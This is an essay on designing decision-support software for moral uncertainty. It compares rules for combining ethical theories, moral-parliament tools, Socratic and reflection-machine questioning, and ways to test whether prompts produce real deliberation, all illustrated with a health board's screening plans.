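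Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, answer that two theories count as one if you are certain they will never disagree about what to do. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this splits theories too finely. Someone could have a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 slightly different theories that favour the worse off. She would have to follow utilitarianism, although she is 98 per cent sure it is wrong.

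A program can avoid this by adding up the credence behind each option. Plan A still wins with 0.4. But suppose the consent theory forbids Plan A and permits both of the others. Plan C is then acceptable on two theories with a combined credence of 0.6, so it wins. A designer who stores "consent is a limit" therefore has to specify what the theory recommends among the options that meet the limit.

Both rules also fail to account for how much is at stake. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine Kira choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has a credence of 0.4 that only human welfare matters, 0.3 that pigs count but clams don't, 0.1 that all animals count, and 0.2 that eating pork is absolutely forbidden. Under the first theory, her most credible, she should order the pie because she would enjoy it most. The linguine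 is the option most likely to be permissible, at 0.5. Yet the curry is the only dish that would not be seriously wrong under any of her theories, and choosing it means giving up a little pleasure.

### Voting

A program can also treat the theories as voters, with votes in proportion to their credence, and compare the plans in pairs:

- Plan A beats Plan B by 0.7 to 0.3.
- Plan B beats Plan C by 0.7 to 0.3.
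- Plan C beats Plan A by 0.6 to 0.4.

The results form a cycle, so no plan beats both of the others. This is a familiar problem in voting theory, and it lets whoever sets the order of comparisons determine the winner. If the board compares Plan A with Plan B and then puts the winner against Plan C, it ends up with Plan C. Starting with B against C leads to Plan A, and starting with C against A leads to Plan B.

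One way to break the circle is to choose the plan whose worst defeat is smallest, which is Plan A because it loses only by 0.6 to 0.4. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a manager choosing between three job applicants, with the same pattern of rankings and credences, and they agree that the first choice of the 0.4 theory should win. But they reject this method in general, because gaining confidence in a theory can lead to a result that is worse by that theory's own standard. In one example, a military commander raises her credence in a theory from one sixteenth to a quarter, and the winner changes to a plan that the theory ranks lower than the old winner.

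They prefer the Borda rule, which gives points for each place in a ranking. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for last, the totals are:

- Plan A: 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.1
- Plan B: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.0
- Plan C: 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9

The Borda rule's main attraction is that it gives options credit for ranking second. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who is confident that a man is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She can convict him, call a retrial or acquit him. The theory she finds most credible, with a credence of 0.35, favours conviction, while the other two rank it last. All three theories rank a retrial first or second, and the Borda rule selects it.

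However, anyone who can add options to the list can manipulate the points. Suppose a member of staff who likes Plan B adds Plan B2, which invites people by telephone and does slightly worse than Plan B on both benefit and the worst off. Nobody would choose Plan B2, but adding it changes the points for the four plans to 3, 2, 1 and 0, and Plan B now beats Plan A by 2.0 to 1.8.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

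Rankings leave out how much better one option is than another. MacAskill and colleagues use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons a theory gives for choosing an option. When theories score choiceworthiness on a common scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend multiplying each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, then adding the results.

They argue that people already deal with uncertainty about facts in this way, and that moral uncertainty is not different enough to need another method. Suppose Sophie is sure that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether a chicken is one. She may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or about which experiences make a creature a person, which is a moral one. It would be odd if she had to find out which kind of doubt she had before she could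 decide whether to eat chicken.

The board's credences happen to equal the weights it chose earlier, so the totals using the scores from 0 to 1 are again 0.60 for Plan C, 0.50 for Plan B and 0.49 for Plan A, which is the reverse of the Borda order.

The main reason is that the two methods treat the consent theory differently. Plan C ranks second on that theory, so the Borda rule puts it halfway between Plan B and Plan A. The scores treat Plans B and C as equally good because both respect consent. If the board scored Plan C at 0.5 on the consent theory instead of 1, Plan C's total would fall to 0.45 and Plan B would win. So the recommendation depends on how much people who insist on consent care about total benefit once a plan respects consent, which the board has probably never discussed.

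### Putting theories on the same scale

The scores from 0 to 1 also assume that the worst plan is equally bad, and the best equally good, under every theory. Someone who believes in a right to consent may object that screening people without asking is far worse than losing some years of benefit. If the board accepts this and scores the breach at −10 instead of 0, Plan A's total falls to −2.51.

Although the board wanted consent to be a limit, the consent theory would now determine the choice even if the board hardly believed it. The table shows the credence at which the theory keeps Plan A from ranking first, if the remaining credence is split 4 to 3 between the other two theories.

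| Score for breaching consent | Plan A's total with a credence of 0.3 | Credence that is enough to stop Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| −10 | −2.51 | 0.024 |
| −1,000 | −299.51 | 0.0003 |

Philosophers call this fanaticism. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Someone who thought the theory almost certainly false might still have to arrange her life around not killing insects.

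The theories have no common unit, so a designer can't fix the problem by looking up the correct number. Even similar theories can be hard to match. Suppose one counts years of life, and another counts the square root of the years each person lives, so that extra years matter more for people who have had fewer. A drug would give a patient nine more years. For a 16-year-old, the benefit under the second theory is √25 − √16 = 1, so one of its units seems to be worth nine years. For a 64-year-old, the benefit is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one unit seems to be worth about 17 years. MacAskill and colleagues use this case to show that agreement about one patient doesn't establish an exchange rate between the theories.

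The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and its worst as equally bad, as the scores from 0 to 1 do. Sepielli called this arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average. MacAskill and colleagues think that aiming to give each theory "equal say" can answer this objection, but that Lockhart's method doesn't achieve that aim. They instead stretch or shrink each theory's scores until all the theories have the same variance, a measure of how far scores spread around their average.

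Applying this method to the three plans alone gives Plan C 0.13, Plan A −0.04 and Plan B −0.09. Scoring the breach at −10 doesn't change these results, because the method shrinks the consent theory's scores until their spread matches that of the others. This prevents fanaticism here, but it would also inflate the scores of a theory under which the choice hardly mattered. Calibrating the theories over many decisions would reduce that problem, but few designers could list those decisions.

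Some theories may not provide scores at all, and MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's is plausibly one of them. Kant held that murder is worse than lying and lying worse than failing to help someone, but it makes little sense to ask how much worse. For theories that only rank options, they recommend the Borda rule. If the board followed their advice, it would choose Plan A if its three theories only provide rankings, and Plan C if they provide scores that need equalising. The board would therefore first have to decide whether its theories provide scores, which is a difficult question in moral philosophy.

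### Bargaining in a moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) sketched a different approach, an imaginary parliament that he called "a kind of metaphor", and Newberry and Ord developed it further. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, so the board's parliament has 40 delegates for total benefit, 30 for consent and 30 for the worst off. The delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises before they vote.

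Newberry and Ord suggest having the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so there is no risk of choosing something that almost every delegate opposes. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but because these delegates are imaginary, we can assume they keep believing in the lottery.

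With only three plans, the delegates have little to offer each other. The 40 who want Plan A would do worse under any deal for Plan B or C. The consent delegates could vote for Plan C to defeat Plan A, but they believe a lottery will decide the outcome, and switching their votes from B to C would leave Plan A's chance in that lottery at 40 per cent. If nobody switches, Plan A wins with 40 votes, although 60 delegates prefer Plan C to Plan A.

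This changes if we add Plan D, which asks hospital patients for their consent and also sends a van to the nearest villages. It provides 84 years of healthy life, 30 of them to the worst-off group. The table compares Plan D with the lottery, scoring each group's results on a separate scale from 0 to 1.

| Delegates | Average result of the lottery | Result of Plan D |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 0.55 | 0.60 |
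| Consent | 0.60 | 1 |
| Worst off | 0.41 | 0.57 |

Every group prefers Plan D to the lottery, and the program reaches this result without comparing one theory's scores with another's. Plan D would also win under pairwise voting, the Borda rule and expected choiceworthiness. Only rules that count first choices alone would still select Plan A. The board probably gains more from somebody thinking of Plan D than from choosing the ideal rule, and a program that scores a fixed list of plans can't help anyone think of a new one.

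Newberry and Ord also claim that a parliament finds compromises that expected choiceworthiness misses, but it favours them only if its designer makes the delegates cautious. Suppose the board has equal credence in two theories. The first gives plan A 10 and plan B 0, the second gives the reverse, and both give plan C 4. The expected scores are 5, 5 and 4, so plan C loses, though many people would choose it to avoid doing something terrible by the standard of either theory. A delegate who faces an even chance of 10 or 0 can expect 5 on average, so she would accept plan C's 4 only if she disliked gambling.

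The parliament has other weaknesses, which Newberry and Ord acknowledge. It can produce the same cycles as pairwise voting. If it takes decisions one at a time, delegates can't concede something they care little about in return for something important later. If it takes all decisions together, nobody can work out what it would decide. Political theorists also disagree about how to design a parliament.

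### The combining rule is a moral choice

With the same three theories and the same credences, any plan can win. Plan A wins under both the most credible theory and the Borda rule, and Plan C wins on expected choiceworthiness. Plan B wins if someone adds a worse copy of it, or if the consent theory gives enough weight to the total.

Newberry and Ord show that each rule for combining theories amounts to a constitution for a parliament. Following the most credible theory is like letting the largest party govern alone. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness is like holding a vote in which every delegate scores every option and the highest total wins. Choosing between these rules means deciding how far a large group may overrule a small one and how much extra influence strong objections should have, and people disagree about those questions for moral reasons.

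A designer may combine several theories to avoid imposing her own, but the rule she uses to combine them favours some theories over others. Assigning credences to the rules as well doesn't solve this, because she would then need a rule for combining the rules. Somebody eventually has to choose a rule and defend it. A buyer who reads that a product "balances several ethical theories" should ask which rule it uses and what it would have recommended under two other rules.

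### The Moral Parliament Tool

Software for combining ethical theories that disagree already exists. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released its Moral Parliament Tool in 2024 and a healthcare version in October 2025. *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, describes the healthcare version, which lets the user choose among eight rules for combining the theories.

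They tested it with six invented worldviews, such as Utilitarian, Libertarian and Rule of Rescue, which puts people in immediate danger first. The six had equal numbers of delegates and had to divide a budget between five projects against COVID-19. The results depended heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| Most credible theory | No result, because all six have equal support |
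| Borda | Vaccine outreach |
| Approval voting | Vaccine outreach and vaccine research |
| Expected choiceworthiness | All to vaccine research |
| Best result for the least satisfied worldview | Spread very evenly over the projects |
| Each worldview spends its own share | Several projects, but nothing for enforcing mask mandates |

The tool shows disagreement both before and after it combines the worldviews. Beforehand, it charts the score each worldview gives each project, as Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* illustrates. A user can see that Rule of Rescue favours antiviral drugs for hospitals, while the Libertarian worldview strongly opposes mask mandates. Afterwards, the tool reports details such as which worldview is least satisfied or which ones approved of the result. Only half of the voters approved of the winner under approval voting,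 and a user who saw only the winner might have assumed broad agreement.

The worldviews deserve as much suspicion as the rules. The published settings for the Utilitarian weight benefits to children at 0.42 times benefits to adults, and benefits to the elderly at 0.13 times. Many utilitarians count everyone's well-being equally and would object to these numbers. Users can change the settings if they notice them.

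The tool also handles absolute prohibitions badly. It scores mask mandates slightly below zero for autonomy and adds this to their other effects, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that simple subtraction misrepresents theories that contain such prohibitions. In a funding proposal, Rethink Priorities added that some users may not know the tool's moral principles or how to state their credences. A board member who picks 0.3 because it sounds moderate gives the program a number that means very little, yet the result can depend heavily on that number, as the clinic case shows.

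Clatterbuck and colleagues propose surveys to find out which rules people consider fairest. The six participants in their published examples are hypothetical, so the examples show what the software can do but not whether it helps a real board decide.

### Showing the conflict and combining nothing

A designer can also leave out the combining step and have the program list each plan's advantages and drawbacks for the board. The program could safely remove any plan that every theory ranks below the same other plan, as it would Plan B once Plan D is on the list. The board would choose among the remaining plans.

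Volkman and Gabriels (2023) propose a more ambitious version in *AI Moral Enhancement*, with several AI conversation partners, each trained in a different tradition, that argue with the user and with one another. One might speak as the Stoic philosopher Epictetus and another as Confucius. The user remains in charge, like an editor who is also helping to write the book.

Volkman and Gabriels developed the idea in response to Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, who had proposed a neutral Socratic assistant that would check facts, concepts and logic. They object that Socrates had opinions, and that bland questions from no particular standpoint teach people little. They compare ethics to science, where individual researchers favour their own hypotheses and rely on rivals to find the mistakes. They add that no competent philosopher would tell a student to read one book and consider the subject finished.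 A system that argues from only one theory may also persuade users to adopt it, and *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) investigates whether such influence can last for weeks.

The proposal avoids the problem of scales because nobody has to express Epictetus's and Confucius's views in the same units, but somebody still has to choose which traditions to include. A user who never hears from the Confucian partner won't know what she has missed. If one language model produces all the partners, they may also use different vocabulary but share the same blind spots. A tester could check this by having followers of each tradition judge whether its partner argues as they would.

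Volkman and Gabriels concede that a "bewildering array" of views makes moral decisions harder, but they consider this a benefit because people become wiser by working through difficulties. That answer suits a student but is little help to a doctor who must decide which of two patients gets the only bed. A board also has to decide eventually, and if it votes after looking at the conflict, the vote is itself a combining rule. But its members know that they are voting and can answer for the result.

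### Picking the theory that suits

A more serious objection is that showing users every theory lets them pick whichever one supports what they already wanted. A director who prefers Plan A because it is easy to run can say she is following consequentialism, when without the software she might have had to admit that she was avoiding work.

Volkman and Gabriels think critics exaggerate the related worry that users may become more consistently wrong. They argue that most people have some decent values, which better information and clearer thinking can strengthen. The director is a harder case because she has no settled values for the program to make consistent. Next month she may cite patients' rights to block a plan she dislikes.

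Combining the theories wouldn't stop her. She could raise the credence in total benefit, choose the Borda rule or add a copy of her favourite plan, and the program would then give her a number that looked more objective than her own opinion. If she openly picks a theory, her colleagues can see her choice and what the other theories would have recommended. Rival conversation partners could also press her on the patients nobody asked. This protection is weaker when she works alone, because she can close the program.

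As with the weights in the Markkula Center's app, the order of the steps can make picking harder. The program could ask the director which considerations should decide a screening programme, and why, before it shows her which plan each theory favours. It could then save her answer and show it to her at the next decision. If she dismissed consent in March and relies on it in April, she may have a good reason, because the cases may differ. The program can ask her what changed and show her answer to the rest of the board.

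## Writing questions that make the user think

If a health director dismissed consent in March but relies on it in April, a program could ask her why, but someone has to write that question and decide when she sees it. This is harder than it sounds, because a question she can answer without thinking won't prompt her to deliberate.

Some designers write every question in advance. Others have the program respond to what the user says, or wait until she has chosen and then challenge that choice.

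### A maze of fixed questions

Tansley, Kirk and Fisher wanted a tool for teaching ethics to working managers at a British business school. They couldn't find a suitable one, so they built the web tool they describe in *Navigating the Maze*. It uses ten "frames", or ethical angles on a decision, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Frames |
|---|---|
| Probity | Principle, fairness, do no harm |
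| Ethical character and culture | Conscience, virtue, decency, legality |
| Consequences | Overall happiness, corporate social responsibility, the organisation's own interests |

The manager first writes down what she is thinking of doing, why, and whom it will affect. She then answers a series of questions, and each answer determines what comes next. In the team's example, a bank is considering sponsoring a football club in a country where a minister has a doubtful reputation. The manager's route through the questions depends on whether she is thinking mainly of stakeholders (everyone with an interest in the decision) or of shareholders.

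| Starting from stakeholders | Starting from shareholders |
|---|---|
| Would the payment give you a guilty conscience? Yes | Is it legal? Yes |
| Does it break a fundamental principle you try to live by? No | Is it in the bank's short-term interests? Yes |
| Would it bring more pleasure than pain overall, and not just for the bank? Yes | Would it do serious and direct harm to individuals? Yes |
| Do the plans accept that some people will lose, and limit the harm? Yes | Does the bank have the courage to give up its short-term interests and refuse? No |
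| Do they take account of the bank's long-term interests? Yes | Could the bank do anything to reduce the harm? Yes |
| Is it legal? Yes | Would doing so be in the bank's interests? Yes |
| **Suggestion:** sponsor the team | **Suggestion:** sponsor the team and reduce the harm |

The shareholder route is the more worrying of the two. The manager has said that the sponsorship would seriously harm people and that the bank lacks the courage to refuse it, yet the tool suggests going ahead because reducing the harm happens to suit the bank.

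The team included ten frames partly to prevent "ethical cherry picking", where managers use whichever frame suits them. But in this example, a manager who starts from stakeholders never has to say whether anyone would suffer serious, direct harm, and one who starts from shareholders never has to consult her conscience. Neither sees the fairness question, which asks about the effect on the least privileged. The manager also chooses where to start. A designer could fix much of this by taking her through the maze from both starting points and showing her where the answers conflict.

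The tool also asks how confident she is in her answers and gives her percentages for consequences, principles and character. If her confidence is low, it recommends going through the maze again. If it is high, it urges her to take full responsibility for the decision. This may send a manager who is guessing back through the maze, but not one who is confident and wrong, who probably needs the second attempt more.

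The team tried the tool with eight managers from an international bank in London and eight ethics compliance officers from an oil company in the Netherlands. Each group spent about three hours on it. Participants found it accessible and said it made them face difficult issues, but they raised doubts. One asked what "Utilitarian" meant, and another what counted as "harm". A banker wasn't sure that courage had anything to do with morality. Someone at the oil company said engineers like tools, but "we like tools that give us the answer". A colleague objected that "real decision making is informal and often intuitive".

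The praise is weak evidence, because the companies chose people who were interested in ethics, and the tool's designer presented the sessions. A designer can learn more from the doubts, since they came from people inclined to like the tool. The team calls the tool "valid and reliable", but nobody compared decisions made with it to decisions made without it.

### A Socratic assistant

A fixed sequence of questions can include only those its designers thought of. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, proposed a program that would respond to the user's own argument. The user, who has "the first and the final word", first says what she thinks she should do, and the program then looks for weaknesses in her reasons.

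Some of its questions would ask for reasons ("What makes you think that?") or definitions ("What do you mean with this word?"). Others would point out that a claim lacks evidence, that two statements contradict each other or that an argument is invalid. The program would tell the user when few people share her values. It would also use sensors to warn her when she was too tired or hungry, or the room was too noisy, for an important decision. Once she had decided, it would help her work out how to act on it.

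Lara and Deckers prefer this to Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor, which applies values the user has chosen. They think the advisor leaves the user too little to do, so she might decide no better than before if it stopped working. She is also unlikely to question her chosen values, because the advisor takes them as given and she considers it reliable. If a health director tells the advisor she cares only about total benefit, it will recommend Plan A in the clinic case. A Socratic assistant would ask her why total benefit matters more than anything else.

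That is an advantage for someone with time to learn, but it matters less to someone who has thought about her values for years and only wants help applying them to forty options.

Some of the proposed questions are corrections phrased as questions. "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" leaves the user little to do except back down, which is acceptable only if the program has its facts right. "Do you know that this is not a common value?" is worse. Lara and Deckers want it to make people think harder when they depart from common opinion, but an uncommon opinion can be right, as early opposition to slavery was. They also expect users to trust the program more than a human adviser and to find its arguments harder to resist, which fits poorly with their aim of leaving the decision entirely to the user.

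Companies had approached Lara, but nobody had turned the idea into a commercial product by the time Nautilus published an interview about it, after ChatGPT became famous.

### Socratic questions from language models

A designer can now get much of this behaviour by giving instructions to a language model. In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, each play four characters, one of them a Socratic questioner who refuses to give direct answers. The models responded to six dilemmas, including one in which an employee has discovered fraud but fears losing their job. Two people rated the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities, including support for the user's autonomy, willingness to challenge the user, and recognition of the user's emotions.

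The Socratic character had the highest average score, 5.95. A "virtue exemplar", who combined questions with sympathy and advice, averaged 5.64. But when Wu and colleagues multiplied each average by a measure of how even the six scores were, the virtue exemplar scored higher, 5.36 to 4.60. A designer who mainly wants challenging questions has little reason to care about evenness, so the Socratic character may suit her better. No real users took part, so the scores describe the replies, not their effect on people.

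Other tools also use a language model to help people think about ethics, but they do it by giving advice. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) presents a prototype for social scientists preparing a study for an ethics committee. The researcher enters her field, country and proposal, and the software sends them to Claude Sonnet 4 with detailed instructions. Within about a minute she receives a report that checks the proposal against principles such as informed consent, recommends changes and rates the ethical risk from 1 to 5.

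Grohmann tested EthicAlly on 25 proposals, and it found the intended problem in all but one. ChatGPT had written the proposals to specification, so problems in real ones may be harder to find. In one test proposal, a hospital consultant plans to interview patients on his own ward. EthicAlly's report explained that patients who depend on him for treatment cannot freely refuse, and recommended that someone else recruit them.

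The report's advice is good and may be all a busy researcher wants, but he reads it before he has had a chance to notice the problem himself. A designer could have the software first ask him, "What might a patient worry about if she turned you down?" and show the report after he answers.

### Reflection machines

Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Reflection Machines*, propose a second program for doctors who already use decision support. It takes in the patient's data, the first program's recommendation and, optionally, information about the doctor, such as how long she took to decide. It then asks questions that challenge the choice she is about to make. The questions come from:

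- the weakest evidence for her choice;
- the strongest evidence for the alternative;
- missing evidence that could have changed the recommendation, such as the result of a test that nobody ran.

The team illustrates the need for such a machine with the case of a 40-year-old man who had had back pain for more than a year, was taking morphine and couldn't work. After 500 metres of walking, the pain got worse and spread to both legs, but the leg pain went away when he rested. He tended to lean forward and found walking downhill harder than uphill. A decision support tool used his questionnaire answers to estimate his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28 per cent. His surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment instead.

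When the pain continued, a physiotherapist on the programme wondered whether he had spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spine that can press on the nerves. A scan confirmed it, and three months after surgery he had no symptoms. A reflection machine might have raised the same possibility earlier by asking the surgeon, "What would explain leg pain that starts with walking and stops with rest?" It might also have asked whether a scan could change her mind.

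This example is easier than most because the diagnosis is already known. A machine that relies on the same questionnaires as the original tool may have no record of how the patient walks. The same question could also lead to scans that many other patients don't need. Haselager and colleagues accept that somebody has to measure whether the machine improves decisions, and leave open when and how often it should ask questions.

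The method can be adapted for moral decisions. Suppose the health director in the clinic case has chosen Plan A, which screens hospital patients without asking them. The weakest evidence for the plan may be the estimate of 100 years of healthy life, which assumes that patients will keep coming to the hospital if they find out about the screening. The missing evidence is how many patients would agree to be screened if asked.

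The strongest evidence for an alternative is harder to identify in ethics than in medicine. Plans B and C both respect consent, and Plan C also gives the worst-off group 45 years instead of 20. A medical program can rank evidence by how much each fact changes the probability that surgery will help, but the designer can't use such a probability to decide whether ignoring consent is a stronger objection to Plan A than giving the worst-off group 25 fewer years. She has to rank the objections herself or have the program raise both.

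### Ten subjects for a question

*A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten types of questions that a reflection machine could ask. The types come from combining a classification of Socratic questions used in teaching with a collection of more than 50 questions that people ask about AI systems. The examples here apply them to a board whose software has recommended Plan A.

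| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Information about the case | How old are the figures for the villages? |
| Relevance of the data | Do years of healthy life cover the distress of a false alarm? |
| The dataset behind the system | Did the earlier studies include people in remote areas? |
| Whether the recommendation follows | Does Plan A do better because it screens more people? |
| Alternatives | Could the hospitals screen the same people but ask first? |
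| The user's assumptions | Why do you think patients wouldn't mind? |
| Preferences of those affected | What kind of screening do the villagers want? |
| Consequences | What might patients do if they found out? |
| Changes that could help | What would let the mobile clinic reach more people? |
| Behaviour of the model | How far could the estimates fall before another plan won? |

A list like this helps a designer notice gaps. If all her questions are about data, she can see that none of them makes the user think about the people affected. The list also helps her turn an explanation into a question. Suppose a program's estimate for the man with back pain depended mainly on his low mood. The program could ask the surgeon whether the pain might be causing the depression, instead of displaying "low mood: main factor".

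Fischer and colleagues discussed the list with two medical and three educational researchers, who thought it would be useful. The medical researchers warned that the questions should help users, not irritate them, and one suggested briefly explaining why each question is worth the user's time. The team has not yet tested whether the questions improve decisions.

### Open and leading questions

Suppose the health director has provisionally chosen Plan A, and a program displays the question "What persuaded you?" She answers that Plan A provides more years of healthy life than any other plan. The next question is "Who might object?" She mentions the villagers, who would get only 20 of the 100 years, but not the hospital patients. The program then displays a more specific question, "What would the patients know about the test?" She writes "Nothing," and adds that she isn't comfortable with that.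 When the program prompts her to say what would make her more comfortable, she suggests a trial in which nurses ask for consent and record how many people refuse.

The program has not told her that Plan A is wrong. She could have considered the patients' side and still kept her choice, reasoning that hospital patients expect routine tests and that an extra 20 years of healthy life justify one more test.

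The order of the questions also matters. Each of these brings up consent in a different way:

| Type | Question |
|---|---|
| Open | What matters most to you in this decision? |
| Focused | How have you taken the patients' consent into account? |
| Leading | Shouldn't patients decide what happens to their own bodies? |

The open question shows whether the director notices the issue of consent by herself, but if she has already overlooked it, she may well do so again. The focused question raises the issue and lets her decide how much it matters. The leading question also supplies the answer. Starting with open questions and then narrowing them gives her a chance to notice the issue before the program mentions it.

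*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) shows how hard it is to write a rule against leading questions. The instructions for one of its chatbots require short, neutral questions, one at a time, and forbid introducing new viewpoints. The chatbot is also supposed to help users explore what they have overlooked. If the director never mentions the patients, the chatbot can hardly ask about them without introducing a new viewpoint. A designer should let the program introduce a consideration, as long as it doesn't tell the user what to conclude.

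A question can also be leading because of the facts it includes, even when those facts are correct. "Why should the villagers get only 20 of the 100 years?" makes Plan A look unfair. "Why should the villagers give up half of what Plan A offers them?" makes Plan B look unfair, since it would give them only 10 years. The program could avoid this by showing the figures for all three plans and asking the director what she thinks of them.

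Nudges influence a choice without removing any options. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, similarly accepts nudges that encourage people to reflect but objects to those that use their mental shortcuts to push them towards a particular option. Users may not notice the push. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that people liked a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgements about as much as a neutral one.

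Designers can check for leading questions by having the program interview three imaginary directors who each support a different plan. If the supporter of Plan A must defend ignoring consent while the supporter of Plan C only has to say when the mobile clinic can start, its questions are biased towards Plan C. The program should also ask the supporter of Plan C why 40 fewer years of healthy life are acceptable.

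### Before or after the user commits

A user who is asked a question before she has formed a view may consider more options because she has no position to defend. But she may not know enough to give a useful answer, and the question could determine which issues she thinks about first. A question asked after she has chosen can challenge that choice, but she may respond by looking for better arguments for it.

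A reasonable compromise is to have the director record a provisional choice and her main reason before she sees any recommendation. The program can then question her before she makes the choice final, ideally before she tells anyone else, because she will find it embarrassing to change her mind after announcing Plan A to the newspapers. Lara and Deckers's assistant also starts from the user's own answer. A reflection machine that questions her only after she has seen a recommendation can still catch mistakes, but the recommendation may already have strongly influenced her first view.

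Participants in the *Navigating the Maze* trials had different ideas about when to use the tool. One wanted to use it early to organize their thoughts, another wanted to use it halfway through to test a gut feeling, and a third suggested using it to review old policies. These uses call for different questions. "Who will this affect?" is most useful at the beginning, while "What is the best argument for Plan C?" only works if the user already knows the plans. A board reviewing last year's decision should ask what it expected to happen and what happened.

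### Which decisions should trigger a question

Suppose staff at the health service make 1,000 decisions a year with the software and overlook a serious moral issue in 50 of them. If the program asks a question every time, only one question in 20 will come when staff have missed something, so they will soon learn to click through.

Now suppose the designer finds a trigger that picks out 40 of those 50 decisions but also goes off unnecessarily in 95 others. Staff then get 135 questions a year, about 30 per cent of which are needed. The program still asks nothing in 10 cases where staff have missed something, and they may take its silence as approval. Asking about a random tenth of the remaining 865 decisions would make silence less reassuring. But it would add about 86 questions a year and catch only one of the 10 missed cases on average, so the designer has to decide whether the benefit is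 worth the extra interruptions.

Fischer and colleagues suggest that a question would be useful when the patient differs greatly from those in the system's data, or is just short of a cut-off, for example if the patient is 48 and the system handles people over 50 differently. A question would also be useful when two methods of explaining the recommendation give different results about which facts mattered most.

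These are signs that a recommendation may be unreliable, but a recommendation can raise a moral problem even when the system has calculated everything correctly. For moral decisions, useful triggers include:

- an option that breaks a limit or comes close to one;
- a harm to people who get little of the benefit or had no say;
- a ranking that changes when the weights change slightly;
- an action that would be difficult to reverse;
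- a user who accepts a recommendation much faster than usual.

Plan A would trigger a question because it ignores consent, no matter how large its benefit. Using speed as a trigger is more questionable. Staff may resent the monitoring, and once they know about it, they can wait ten seconds before clicking. They may also decide quickly because they are experienced.

The designer could instead provide a button that users press when they want a question. This doesn't interrupt anyone, and it suits people like the bank manager who wanted help organizing their thoughts. But someone who hasn't noticed a moral problem has no reason to press the button, so it can't replace automatic triggers for serious decisions.

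### The framework behind the questions

Lara argues that an assistant can remain neutral between moral views if it relies on procedural criteria, which govern how people reason rather than what they conclude. But these criteria can also favour one moral view. Lara and Deckers want the program to object when a user justifies one action by its effect on everyone's happiness and another by respect for persons. The user would then have to name a higher principle that makes the two justifications consistent. A doctor who follows principlism may not have one, and the program would treat her moral view as a flaw in her reasoning.

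The list from Fischer and colleagues is also one-sided. It has types of question about consequences and about what people prefer, but none about whether the recommendation would violate someone's rights. This is understandable in a list designed mainly to stop people from trusting machines too much. But a health board that used it without additions would spend more time on outcomes than on duties.

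When a language model writes the questions, the framework is in its instructions. Grohmann had Claude draft the instructions for EthicAlly, then revised them, adding an explicit reference to the Nuremberg Code because of Austria's responsibility for Nazi crimes. She divided the principles into essential ones, which every proposal must meet, and contextual ones, such as cultural sensitivity, which apply where relevant. Someone from a country with a different history might have divided them differently. She published her reasons, so other researchers can disagree with them.

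Fischer and colleagues advise against having language models write the questions, since the results may be irrelevant or unreliable. They prefer that designers write them with experts. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a chatbot for student essays that reduces this risk by writing and selecting questions in separate steps. Several generators propose questions, and a "judge", another call to a language model, selects one. The judge's first criterion is relevance to a weakness in the essay, and its second is whether the student can answer the question without outside research.

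That second criterion makes sense for a student at her desk. In the clinic case, it would count against "What kind of screening do the villagers want?", because somebody would have to go and ask them. The judge would tend to prefer questions about figures the board already has, and the villagers' views would get less attention, even though nobody intended it.

A designer should publish the questions along with the rule for selecting them. She can also count how often the program asks about each concern over a year. If 60 per cent of its questions concern total benefit and 5 per cent concern the worst off, it directs users' attention toward total benefit, much as a set of weights would. Before the program goes into use, she could invite a villager, a hospital patient and a nurse to add a question each.

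## Testing whether prompts produce deliberation

A designer can publish her questions and count how often each concern comes up without learning whether the questions make anyone think harder. She needs a way to measure deliberation, but every obvious measure can increase even when nobody deliberates.

### What each measure can mistake for deliberation

The health service could give some of its managers a program that displays questions about decisions like the clinic case, and give the others the same program without the questions. It could then compare the two groups in at least six ways.

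| Measure | What can pass for deliberation |
|---|---|
| Users' own reports | Liking the program, or wanting to please its makers |
| Time spent | Confusion, slow software or a phone call |
| Number of considerations raised | A long list that nobody weighed |
| Quality of written reasons | Fluent prose, or good excuses for a choice already made |
| Changed decisions | Giving in to a hint |
| Later performance without prompts | Guessing that the test is about ethics |

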